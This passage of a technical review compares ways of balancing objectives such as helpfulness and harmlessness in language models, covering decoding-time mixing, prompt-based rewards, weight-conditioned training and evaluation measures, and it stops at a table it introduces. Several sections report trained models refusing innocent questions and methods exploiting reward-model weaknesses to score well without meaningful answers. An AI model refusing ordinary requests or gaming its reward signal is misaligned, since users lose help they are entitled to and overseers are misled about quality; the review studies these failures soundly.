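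All the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two for the unchanged model's response. RMOD won 59.1 per cent of the time, against 57.6 per cent for the same decoding procedure with equal weights and 52.8 to 54.6 per cent for models tuned on both objectives. Computing the weights instead of keeping them equal added only 1.5 points, which could be chance even if this test used the 1,024 prompts used elsewhere in the study. Differences were larger when reward models scored the responses, with RMOD's win rate up to 20 per cent higher than the baselines'.

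On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions scored on five objectives, safety scored lowest. Decoding with equal weights improved the other objectives but lowered safety, while RMOD raised safety with little loss on the others. On a third dataset, where the objectives were values such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD beat equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

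Generating 100 tokens took 3.28 seconds with RMOD, 3.14 with equal weights and 0.32 with the model alone. Solving for the weights therefore adds less than 5 per cent, but RMOD takes about ten times as long as ordinary generation, mostly because of the 16 candidate continuations. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on RMOD's responses. It runs at the ordinary speed and won 57.9 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Fine-tuning may be the better choice for a busy service, but it changes the model.

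### Rewards drawn from prompts

Every method above needs a trained scorer, and a user may want something for which no reward model exists. A language model already responds to instructions, so the change in its predictions when it receives an instruction can serve as a reward.

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts for each objective, an expert prompt that encourages it and an adversarial prompt that discourages it. The method contrasts the model's predictions under the two prompts, since a token that is much more probable under the expert prompt presumably serves the objective. It then combines the contrasts to balance the objectives. Fu and colleagues report a better-spread Pareto front than earlier methods, with no training. With two prompts per objective, three objectives require six sets of predictions for every token.

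MATO, from Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, uses a single prompt per objective, such as "use concise language". The reward for a token is

β · log( p₀(token | text, instruction) / p₀(token | text) )

This would be the reward that DPO recovers from a tuned model if an expert's probability replaced the instructed model's. The substitution works only as well as the model follows the instruction. To test this, Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score responses on each objective. The prompt-based rewards' ranking of the objectives matched the judges' in 66 to 72 per cent of cases, so the rewards are informative but noisy. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the rewards with human judgements.

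MATO adds up each objective's rewards over the text so far and changes the user's weights accordingly:

new weight ∝ user's weight · exp(−accumulated reward/τ)

MATO gives more weight to an objective that has fallen behind. The number τ sets how far the weights may move, and a very large τ keeps them as the user set them. MATO then raises the model's predictions under each separate instruction to that objective's new weight, and multiplies the results by its predictions under one prompt that lists all the objectives and the user's weights. Finally, it runs up to 80 small updates on the token probabilities to push them further from those of the uninstructed model.

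The main test used Multifaceted, a dataset of 945 questions, each with four stated preferences about matters such as style and the reader's background. All four had equal weight, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 on each. The table shows the average of the four scores and the lowest.

| Model | Preferences in the prompt: average | MATO: average | Preferences in the prompt: lowest | MATO: lowest |
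|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.78 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 1.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.19 | 4.30 | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.07 | 3.23 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.97 | 4.08 | 2.96 | 3.22 |

Stating the preferences in the prompt accounts for most of the improvement on the larger models. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.66 without any preferences. Adding them to the prompt raised this by 0.53, and MATO added another 0.11. MATO helps more when there are many preferences. With six, it averaged 3.88, compared with 3.51 for the prompt alone.

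On HH-RLHF, MATO had a clearer advantage when the weights on helpfulness and humour varied. Stating the weights in a prompt produced good responses but gave little control over the balance between the two, while MATO's results formed a much better front. The trained methods that Luo and colleagues tested, including MOD, had smooth, well-spread fronts but generally lower scores.

MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token with two objectives and 0.56 with ten, while the prompt alone takes 0.06. Running the differently instructed copies in parallel reduces MATO's time to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds. Luo and colleagues say the prompt alone may be preferable for two to four objectives when speed matters.

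### Overriding the user's weights

RMOD and MATO are hard to reconcile with the idea that users should choose the balance between objectives. A user who wants 80 per cent helpfulness and 20 per cent harmlessness cannot set those weights in RMOD, and MATO may depart from them as soon as the response begins.

Son and colleagues answer that developers often do not know the right weights. Weights chosen on a validation set may not suit later prompts, demographic information does not reliably predict what an individual wants, and records of past conversations may be missing or misleading. They add that some objectives, such as safety, are too important to neglect, but that a model that refuses everything is useless. This is a good argument for using RMOD as a default when no one has stated a preference, but it is much weaker when the user has stated one. Raising the worst score also does not guarantee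 any minimum level of safety, since the best achievable worst score may still be poor.

The case for MATO is different because it starts from the user's weights. Luo and colleagues argue that a model can neglect one preference and let another dominate during generation, so the weights must change for the response to reflect every preference. Whether they must change depends on what the user means by equal weights. In the toy case, equal weights produced a response that did much worse on harmlessness than on helpfulness. That was the right result for a user who values a unit of each equally, but not for one who expected the response to do equally well on both.

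When the user sets unequal weights, the correction can undo much of that choice. At τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become equal once the favoured objective leads by 1.39 in accumulated reward, and at a lead of 3 they become 0.17 and 0.83. Because rewards add up over tokens, a smaller difference per token produces the same lead in a longer response, so the user's choice has less effect there. Luo and colleagues recognise that a plain sum grows with length and lets early imbalances persist. In a test on 100 questions, giving recent tokens more influence raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88.

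The benefit of moving the weights also looks modest. When Luo and colleagues kept the user's weights fixed on Qwen3-0.6B, the average score fell from 2.99 to 2.88 and the lowest score from 1.87 to 1.80. Every preference had equal weight on those questions, which is when rebalancing conflicts least with the user's choice. A developer who wants users to control the balance could reasonably set τ much higher and accept the small loss.

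## The case for training one model that takes the weights as input

Lee and colleagues object to combining experts because no training run optimises the intermediate trade-offs. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to rewarded soups, and instead train one model on many different weightings of the objectives, which it takes as input.

The complaint fails under ideal conditions, because the geometric mean of exact experts is already the model that training would produce. It is stronger when the experts have collapsed, as in Shi and colleagues' example where no combining rule can reliably find the best compromise response. A model trained at equal weights could sample that response, receive a higher reward for it and become more likely to produce it. Training can also correct errors from mixing one token at a time, because the reward applies to the finished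 response.

A developer can supply the user's choice as target scores, as numbers built into the model's parameters, or as a sentence stating the weights.

### Target scores in the prompt

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that RLHF tends to align a model with implicit values that users cannot control at run time. Their method needs only supervised fine-tuning. A prediction model scores each response in a dataset on several attributes. The language model then learns to reproduce each response given the prompt and those scores, so a user can later ask for particular scores. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a 13-billion-parameter model predicting nine labels.

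This training teaches the model which responses go with which scores, but nothing in it checks that a new response earns the scores requested. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points this out and adds a further stage. The trained model generates several responses to each prompt, and a KL loss pulls it towards the distribution that an ideal reward model would imply. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

P(response | scores) ∝ P(scores | response) · P(response)

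with every term also depending on the prompt. In the toy case, asking for 1.5 on both objectives would give the answer with cautions every time. A request for 2 on both matches none of the three responses, so the formula has no answer and the model has to improvise.

*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to trade-offs. It scores every response in the dataset with several reward models, rescales each reward to a common spread and writes the scores into the prompt. RiC trains the model on both good and bad responses so that it learns from a wide range of scores.

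Few responses in the original data do well on several objectives, so RiC generates more. It prompts the model with the maximum score on every objective but one and a random score on the remaining one. It discards responses that fall below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every objective, and fine-tunes on the rest together with filtered examples from the original data. Yang and colleagues found that the first stage alone gave a reasonable front and the second stage improved it.

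Users state weights rather than scores, so RiC has to translate. The obvious translation is linear, with a weight of 0.5 requesting the midpoint of a reward's range. In the toy case, equal weights would then request 1 on both objectives, although the cautious answer earns 1.5 on both. Yang and colleagues instead request the maximum for any objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives. For any lower weight, they use

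target = minimum + N · w · (maximum − minimum)

Equal weights now translate to targets of 2 and 2, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 translate to targets of 2 and 0.8. The paper motivates this rule and others in its family with a simplified optimisation problem. The two rules it tested from this family performed almost identically, and both beat the linear translation.

All these rules depend on the lowest and highest rewards in the training data, so they are sensitive to outliers. In the toy case, harmlessness ranges from 0 to 2, and a weight of 0.25 sets a target score of 1. One additional response scoring −6 would lower that target to −2.

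In RiC, a weight of zero on harmlessness requests the lowest harmlessness score in the data, whereas under linear scalarisation it simply removes harmlessness from the objective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could ask for harmful target scores, and recommend additional checks and filters.

Control by target score can be erratic. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, report that raising an objective's weight in RiC sometimes lowered its score. When Lee and colleagues rescored RiC's responses with reward models that weren't used in its training, its front shrank badly, which suggests that RiC had overfitted to the reward models it was trained with. Both tests come from work on rival methods, but one would expect the second result from training on the scores themselves.

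Target scores also work with preference training. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) puts a target score in the system prompt during DPO, and the trained model's measured quality changed with the target. An ordinary DPO model given the same top-score prompt was not competitive, so the training matters as well as the prompt.

### Weights in the parameters

Panacea, the method from Zhong and colleagues, puts the weights inside the model. It adds a low-rank adapter to each parameter matrix W₀:

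W = W₀ + U · Σ · Vᵀ

U and V are thin matrices and Σ is diagonal. The first eight entries of Σ are learned and are the same for every user. The remaining entries are s·w₁, s·w₂ and so on, where w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights and s is a scale learned separately for each matrix. At every training step, the program draws random weights, inserts them into Σ, measures performance on each objective and updates the adapter to improve the weighted total.

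The learned scale is important. The eight shared entries commonly ranged from 0.01 down to 0.00001, so raw weights between 0 and 1 could overwhelm them. Every fixed scale Zhong and colleagues tried gave a much worse front.

With two objectives, the part of the adapter that depends on the user is s·w₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s·w₂·u₂v₂ᵀ, where u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂ are columns of U and V. Because this is linear in w₁ and w₂, the parameters at equal weights are halfway between the parameters at the two extremes. Panacea therefore still averages parameters, but it trains the extremes and the points between them together. This may worsen performance at the extremes, as it did in the two-parameter example for Bone Soups.

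Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front if the model can reach the best weighted score at every setting and can represent every possible distribution over responses. They call both assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first comes close to assuming the conclusion, and a rank-10 adapter is unlikely to satisfy the second exactly.

The Panacea paper also tests its method on up to ten objectives, including humour, formality, creativity and sycophancy, by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on examples of each. It evaluates the ten-objective model at 715 weightings and finds no sign that performance has levelled off. The scores are the model's losses on held-out responses, which the starting model wrote when prompted for each property. The test shows that one adapter can hold ten settings, but it doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the difference between 25 and 50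 per cent formality.

Conditional Language Policy (2024) also applies the user's weights through the model's architecture. According to Lee and colleagues, it keeps several copies of some parameters and uses the user's weights to combine them.

### Weights as a sentence

A language model can already read instructions, so the simplest interface is to state the weights in the prompt. MO-ODPO, which Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this. According to Lee and colleagues, the model generates two responses under randomly drawn weights, and a standard DPO update then treats the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred.

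This discards the size of the difference. In the toy case, the cautious answer ranks above the full answer, and the full answer above the refusal, at every helpfulness weight between 0.5 and 0.75. The training labels are therefore identical for a user who chooses 0.55 and one who chooses 0.70. Real prompts have far more possible responses, so the order should change more gradually, but some of the information in the weights is still lost. MO-ODPO also has to rescale each reward using its range, since otherwise the reward that varies most would determine the labels.

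When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, the responses barely changed with the weights, and further passes over the data hardly helped. Gupta and colleagues obtained a spread-out front by training a larger model for longer and updating all its parameters. Lee and colleagues suspect that the result depends mainly on how well the starting model follows instructions that specify weights, rather than on a flaw in the method.

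### Training on the weights served worst

A conditioned model is usually trained on weights drawn from a fixed distribution. Training can then improve the average reward by neglecting a difficult region of the weights. If a region receives 10 per cent of the draws, a change that lowers the weighted reward there by 0.1 and raises it by 0.1 everywhere else improves the average by 0.08, so training will favour it.

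Lee and colleagues let the distribution change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, opens each prompt with a sentence that gives the weights as percentages. A system message then describes each objective and tells the model to prioritise those with higher weights. Removing the system message narrowed the range of trade-offs, particularly between humour and helpfulness.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has one positive parameter, α, for each objective. With two objectives, the probability density at weights w₁ and w₂ is proportional to

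w₁^(α₁−1) · w₂^(α₂−1)

When α₁ and α₂ both equal 1, all weightings are equally likely. Larger equal values concentrate the draws around equal weights, while values below 1 push them towards the extremes. If α₁ exceeds α₂, the draws favour the first objective.

MAESTRO treats training as a game:

maximise over models, minimise over α: average of (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

The average covers prompts, responses and weights drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The opponent here chooses what the model trains on. RMOD uses a similar game during generation, but its opponent picks weights for an unchanged model.

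Each round begins with the opponent's move. The model answers eight prompts, each under freshly drawn weights, and the reward models score the responses. Let R be the weighted score of a response and b the average of R over the eight. For each objective i, the program computes

g_i = average of (R − b) · (log w_i − expected log w_i)

α_i becomes α_i · exp(−η · g_i)

where η is a step size, normally 0.1. If the responses with poor scores tended to have an unusually high weight on harmlessness, g is negative for harmlessness and its α rises. Future draws will then put more weight on harmlessness. This is a version of online mirror descent. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the logarithm of α, which keeps α positive. MAESTRO also confines α to between 0.001 and 100.

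For example, if α₁ = α₂ = 1, the expected log weight is −1. Suppose there are only two responses, one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a score of 0.4, and the other with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and a score of 0.6. Then g₁ is −0.049 and g₂ is 0.063, so α₁ rises to 1.005 and α₂ falls to 0.994. A single step hardly changes the distribution, which is sensible because eight responses provide little information.

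For R, the program uses the sigmoid function σ to compare each response's reward with the others in the batch, giving the response a score between 0 and 1 on each objective. If it used raw rewards, an objective with larger numbers would dominate. The scoring also removes the need to know reward ranges in advance. However, the update is no longer a true gradient of the game, and Lee and colleagues call it a heuristic. Ordinary rescaling by the range gave similar fronts.

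Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the model. The program draws weights from the updated distribution for a batch of 64 prompts, and the model generates responses. For each objective, a small predictor attached to the model estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is how far the response's actual reward exceeds that estimate. PPO multiplies each advantage by its weight, adds the results and makes responses with a positive total more likely. It limits the size of each update, and the usual KL penalty applies.

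MAESTRO uses low weighted reward to identify the weights where the model performs worst, but a low reward can mean either that the model is undertrained at those weights or that the objectives conflict there. In the toy case, the exact models earn 1.80 with all the weight on helpfulness, 1.50 with all the weight on harmlessness and 1.21 at equal weights. The opponent would therefore favour weights near the middle even if the model were already perfect. Lee and colleagues find that returns are lowest near the centre, and interpret this as the opponent concentrating on real conflicts. The gap to the best achievable reward would be a better guide, but finding that reward requires a separate training run for each weighting.

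### Three fixed distributions

Whether the moving distribution helps therefore has to be tested. Lee and colleagues trained the same model on HH-RLHF with the parameters for both objectives fixed at 0.5, 1 or 5. A value of 5, which concentrates sampling on balanced weights, gave the best results of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness. It gave the worst for humour against helpfulness, where its front collapsed and a value of 0.5, which samples near the extremes, did better.

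MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered about the same range as the best fixed choice, and its trade-off across that range was somewhat better. The gain on humour and helpfulness was much larger.

This is good evidence that the choice of distribution matters and that a distribution chosen for one pair of objectives may not suit another. It is weaker evidence that the distribution has to change during training, because all three alternatives were symmetric and a wider search might find a fixed distribution that suits each pair. Gupta and colleagues tuned MO-ODPO in this way, and their best parameter was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Such a search requires several training runs, whereas MAESTRO needs one, which is a practical advantage even if a well-chosen fixed distribution would do as well. Lee and colleagues also report better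 fronts than Panacea and RiC with fewer training resources.

### Changing only the prefix

Because MAESTRO's weights are ordinary text, a user can name an objective that the model never trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prefix, and tested it on humour and helpfulness. They also ran the reverse test, on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to the starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

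The transferred model traced most of a front, covering four to five times the range of the starting model, whose responses barely moved. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference rather than merely memorising what to do for two particular objectives.

The result is encouraging, but there is a simpler explanation for some of it. Both pairs include helpfulness, so a model could respond to the helpfulness percentage and ignore the unfamiliar objective. The humour score is higher for brief, casual replies than for long explanations, so a model that gives less detail as the helpfulness percentage falls might raise its humour score without being any funnier. A test on two new objectives whose scores do not depend on length would distinguish between these explanations.

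### Retraining and gaps between weights

Unless such transfer proves reliable, a developer has to retrain the whole model to add an objective, as with Jang and colleagues' conditioned model, or to replace a faulty reward model. With separate experts, the developer only has to retrain the expert that used the faulty reward model.

It therefore helps to know which objectives need a setting. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measures conflict before any training, as the share of response pairs on which two objectives prefer different responses. Lee and colleagues made a similar measurement with reward models and found that, on BeaverTails, the models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked two responses the same way only 26 per cent of the time. For one measure of summary quality and a measure of faithfulness, the figure was 43.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. MAESTRO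 trained on that second pair gave nearly the same response at every setting. Even separate MORLHF runs produced only slightly different results, so a user would gain little from being able to change the setting.

A harder objection is that a conditioned model may not generalise to weightings that training never sampled. MOD's formula applies to every possible weighting, provided its assumptions hold, but no theorem guarantees that a conditioned model will treat "53% helpful" sensibly because it has seen 50 and 60. Zhong and colleagues argue that the error shrinks as training samples more weightings, whereas rewarded soups rely only on the experts. Their argument is reasonable for two objectives, but with ten, the space of weightings is so large that any training run will sample it thinly. Lee and colleagues prove that their model is close to optimal at every setting only if one set of parameters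 can come close to the best result for all weightings at once, and their theory does not show that training will find those parameters.

The model may also respond too weakly to the weights it has seen. If a model with two objectives ignored the weights completely, each objective would count for half on average, so the same KL penalty would hold the model back twice as strongly as it holds back an expert trained on one objective. When Lee and colleagues divided the penalty by the number of objectives, the fronts improved. They take this as a sign that their model had only partly learned to follow the weights. But they also raised the limit on how far the model could move, which may explain some of the gain.

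Training on such inputs earlier might help. *Steerable by Design* (2026) introduces the conditioning during pretraining, before a model learns to hold conversations.

### Routers and weights inferred from the prompt

Some hybrids keep separate experts but train the part that combines them. *Multi-objective large language model alignment with hierarchical experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing single-objective models and extracts a small adapter from each. It merges some of these adapters into further experts and freezes them all. According to Lee and colleagues, it then trains only small routers, which mix the experts nearest to the weights a user requests. This adds a little training for the intermediate trade-offs, but someone must already have tuned a model for each objective.

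*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) infers suitable weights from each prompt instead of taking them from the user. Meta-Aligner does this during training, but still lets a user set the weights afterwards. Its weight network outputs weights for a prompt, the language model responds under them, and the program keeps the top-scoring responses for further fine-tuning. The network then learns to output weights that make those responses more probable, while staying close to weights derived from the responses' reward scores.

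Meta-Aligner converts the weights into a vector and adds it to the model's final internal state, just before the layer that produces logits. That layer is linear, so a given set of weights shifts each token's logit by its own fixed amount at every step, whatever the prompt. The weights might make "sorry" more likely everywhere, but they cannot directly make it more likely only after a dangerous question. They still have some indirect effect on content, because early word choices influence what follows.

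Xu and colleagues also replaced the network's proposals with weights computed directly from reward scores, and with random weights. Of the two, the random weights did better, which they see as evidence against fixed rules for setting weights. The random weights may also have covered the possible settings more evenly. If so, the result supports the conclusion from the fixed-distribution test that a conditioned model depends heavily on which weights it is trained on.

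## Whether combining at inference matches models trained for the trade-off

Most of these methods have been tested against some of the others, usually by the people who proposed them. Each test compares whole Pareto fronts, so its result depends on how the researchers score a front.

Researchers usually run the same test prompts at every setting of the weights, score the responses with reward models, and average the scores to get one point per setting. With two objectives, they usually test 11 settings, in steps of 0.1. With three, the grid is sparser. Lee and colleagues use 13 settings, and Lin and colleagues use 36, but 30 of those give at least one objective no weight.

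Hypervolume summarises the resulting points but does not reflect which weights produced each one. Lee and colleagues therefore add three measures that pair each point with its weights. These are the average weighted reward, or return, which Lin and colleagues also report; the lowest return at any setting; and the gap between the highest and lowest returns.

The toy case shows why the extra measures matter. The table covers three settings (all the weight on helpfulness, equal weights, and all the weight on harmlessness) and three systems. One system gives each user the model for their setting, another gives everyone the equal-weights model, and the third has the two experts swapped by mistake.

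| System | Hypervolume | Average weighted return | Worst-served setting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model at each setting | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 0.59 |
| Equal-weights model at every setting | 1.39 | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Experts swapped | 2.04 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Swapping the experts leaves hypervolume unchanged, even though users who ask for help now get refusals. The gap is smallest for the system that ignores users' preferences, so a small gap is a good result only when the worst-served user's return is also high. Lee and colleagues give the same warning.

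This problem extends beyond language models. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, argue that an agent can ignore the preference weights completely and still score well on the usual measures. *One Model for All* (2026), which trains a conditioned language model, makes a related distinction between alignment to one fixed preference and controllability, where behaviour varies systematically with the user's stated preferences.

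De las Heras Molins and colleagues also criticise the expected utility measure. For each set of weights, it uses the best point anywhere on the front, even if a different setting produced that point. It therefore measures what users could get if a developer relabelled the settings so that each set of weights led to its best point, which may be better than what users get now. GenARM may be an example, since it has a large hypervolume but a low weighted return.

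None of these measures penalizes distance from the reference model, so a method that moves further from it can get a higher reward without balancing the objectives any better.

### Early comparisons with retraining

MORLHF is the natural benchmark because it trains on the trade-off the user asks for. In 2023, Rame and colleagues compared it with parameter averaging, using a version of hypervolume in which lower is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and MORLHF 0.340, so averaging was about 8 per cent worse. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and MORLHF 1.186, so averaging was less than 1 per cent better.

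These were the only two of their text tasks with a full set of retrained models. For technical answers, film reviews and the two-reward assistant test, they retrained only on the equal mix of the two rewards. The averaged models' front passed through or near the point for that mix, which is little evidence about the rest of the front.

A year later, Shi and colleagues tested MOD on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant, with experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD clearly beat parameter averaging on every pair of objectives, but it trailed MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humour. On Reddit summaries, its front was generally above those of both parameter averaging and MORLHF. In a safety test on Alpaca-7B, it came slightly below MODPO's average over three training runs.

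With equal weights on all three assistant objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than that of averaging. Only the direction of this difference is informative, because a reward model's scale has no natural zero and the percentage therefore depends on where zero is set. For example, if the reward rose from 1 to 1.128, adding 1 to every score would reduce the percentage increase to 6.4.

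The wins over MORLHF also need careful interpretation. In theory, nothing can beat a perfect MORLHF run on its own objective, which is the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. If combined experts score higher, either retraining stopped short of its optimum or the combined model gained reward by moving further from the reference. Shi and colleagues could not measure MOD's KL divergence, so their results are consistent with either explanation. The early evidence suggests that combining experts performs only slightly worse than retraining, with a larger gap for some pairs of objectives than others.

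### Averaging against three conditioned models

Lee and colleagues provide the most careful numbers so far. They ran each method with five random seeds on BeaverTails and a summarisation task. The table gives their averages for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails. The best-served column adds the gap they report to the worst-served return.

| Method | Type | Hypervolume | Average weighted return | Worst-served | Best-served | GPU hours |
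|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | averaging | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | averaging | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | conditioned | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | conditioned | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | conditioned | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO led Bone Soups by 1.1 in hypervolume. The standard deviations across seeds were about 0.2 and 0.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The lead was larger on the trade-off between humour and helpfulness, where hypervolume was 8.87 for MAESTRO, 6.98 for Bone Soups, 5.54 for rewarded soups and about 4.5 for each of the other two. On summarisation, MAESTRO and Bone Soups were about level at 1.48 and 1.47, and Panacea had the highest weighted return. The two summarisation objectives barely conflict, so there was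 little trade-off for any method to manage.

Averaging therefore beat two conditioned models and lost to a third. The three conditioned models differ by up to 4 points of hypervolume, while the best of them differs from the best averaging method by 1.1. Developers can evidently learn less from a method's family than from how its designers trained it.

The last two columns show that MAESTRO has the highest return when each method is judged at its worst-served setting, but both averaging methods beat it when each is judged at its best-served setting. The same is true for humour against helpfulness, where the best-served returns were 2.35 for rewarded soups, 2.49 for Bone Soups and 2.19 for MAESTRO. The best-served setting is probably at one end of the scale, where rewarded soups gives the user an unchanged expert. If so, a user who cares about only one objective is better off with an expert,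 and a user who wants a balance is better off with MAESTRO. This fits both the complaint that combined experts are never trained on intermediate trade-offs and the worry that one model serving everyone cannot specialise as fully.

The five-seed tables omit MORLHF. Lee and colleagues plot its fronts and say that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them, but they don't quantify the difference. Those numbers would be useful because their theory assumes that one model can come close to the best result at every setting. They note that the largest shortfall from a retrained model at any setting gives a lower bound on how far that assumption fails.

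### Doubts about the comparison

All of these tests used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, with low-rank adapters and a limit of 128 tokens per response, or about a paragraph. They cannot show how the methods compare on long answers, where a system has more opportunity to drift from the requested balance, or on larger models, which generally follow instructions better.

Lee and colleagues also did not test prediction mixing. They describe MOD in their survey of methods but did not run it, so their results cover parameter averaging, not combination in general. In Lin and colleagues' tests on another base model, MOD's hypervolume was 29 per cent higher than that of rewarded soups. On Llama 2, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 20 per cent higher than that of rewarded soups. These percentages come from different reward scales and reference points, so they do not show whether MOD or MAESTRO performs better.

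Lee and colleagues were testing their own method, but they took some steps to make the comparison fair. They used the same base model, training data and adapter configuration for each method. They also trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better Pareto front each time. However, they left out Bone Soups' final extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. This is a sound reason, but the reported results for Bone Soups are not those of the full method.

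The failed reproduction of MO-ODPO is another reason for caution. Lee and colleagues had no runnable code for it, so they wrote their own version. They tried three learning rates, three distributions of weights and two penalty strengths, but none of these fixed it, and they left the method out of the main results.

They also had to write their own version of Panacea, one of the two conditioned models that lost to averaging, and they tried only three learning rates for it. The score they kept in the table may reflect the method fairly, but it comes from a rival team's reimplementation, run under different conditions from those Panacea's designers had tuned it for.

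### Scoring with different reward models

The reward models were also small. Those for helpfulness and harmlessness were versions of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Lee and colleagues used the same models for training and scoring, so a method could score well by learning the models' quirks.

To check this, they rescored the responses each method had already generated for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, and the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. MAESTRO's lead is more credible as a result, since it is not merely a product of the original scorers.

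It also showed that on HH-RLHF, every method produced models that refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when most of the weight was on harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals a positive score, while the new one gave them a negative score. The problem is smaller on BeaverTails because most of its questions are harmful, so refusing is often right.

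Some of the apparent trade-off on HH-RLHF is therefore a measurement error. A system can extend its front at the harmless end by refusing more ordinary questions, which increases its hypervolume but makes it less useful. The same error probably affects other papers, because the harmlessness model came from the study that introduced Rewards-in-Context, and Lin and colleagues followed that line of work when choosing their reward models for HH-RLHF.

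Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their test on helpfulness and humour, MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD were more likely than prompt-based methods to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving meaningful responses. They suggest that the three trained methods scored lower overall because the test prompts differed from the training data. Their own method needs no training, so they had a stake in this finding, but the yogurt example makes it plausible.

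### What other teams found

Ideally, a team with no method of its own would compare all the existing methods. No such study has settled the question, and the closest substitute is a paper that uses another team's method as a baseline.

These results consistently favor mixing predictions over averaging parameters. MOD outperformed rewarded soups both in Shi and colleagues' own tests and when Lin and colleagues reran the two methods. The judge in *MAVIS* preferred MAVIS's responses to those of both methods, and the margin was wider over rewarded soups than over MOD at both model sizes.

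However, Lin and colleagues' set-up may have put averaging at a disadvantage. They trained the experts with DPO at β = 0.01 and a fairly high learning rate. A penalty that weak lets the experts move far apart, and averaging should do worst when they are far apart. *LLMdoctor* (2026) used the same base model, dataset, learning rate and β for its own versions of these baselines. Agreement between papers like these is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because they repeat one set-up instead of testing the methods under varied conditions.

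Baselines can also change from one paper to the next. *Preference Orchestrator* describes rewarded soups as a weighted average of the experts' outputs. That is prediction mixing, so it is unclear which method its figures for rewarded soups represent.

Retrained models are the rarest baseline. Lin and colleagues include none, and Xu and colleagues left some MORLHF results out of their tests of Meta-Aligner because of the compute required. Most papers thus compare substitutes that need less compute with each other, and only a few check how far these fall short of retrained models.

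Luo and colleagues did include retraining in their test. MORLHF (retraining), Rewards-in-Context (conditioning) and MOD (mixing) were the methods that produced smooth, well-spread fronts, so all three approaches gave users reasonable control over the balance. This result is hard to reconcile with the collapse of Rewards-in-Context in Lee and colleagues' tests, though the objectives and scorers were different.

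There is little evidence from larger models. Lin and colleagues used small models to steer a 65-billion-parameter model, but they left out ordinary MOD and rewarded soups because both would have required training two models of that size. The TÜLU experiment went up to 13 billion parameters but did not include a retrained model.

Human judgements are rarer still. Jang and colleagues did not test intermediate weights, but in their test human judges and GPT-4 ranked the conditioned model and the averaged experts in opposite orders. This is a reason to distrust rankings based only on automatic scores.

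The results favor mixing predictions rather than averaging parameters, if the extra computation is acceptable. They also suggest that either method can come close to retraining when the objectives do not conflict too sharply. The best evidence that training for the trade-off helps is MAESTRO's lead over averaging at intermediate weights, but that result comes from one team and one small model, and nobody has compared MAESTRO with MOD.

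### Equal steps in the weights

Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result that, with linear scalarisation, evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on a Pareto front. Moving harmlessness from 20 to 30 per cent may therefore have a very different effect from moving it from 70 to 80, though a user would probably expect about the same change.

The toy case behaves this way even with exact training. The table shows the optimal model's refusal rate and average helpfulness as the weight on helpfulness rises. It covers the usual KL penalty (β = 1) and a much weaker one (β = 0.1).

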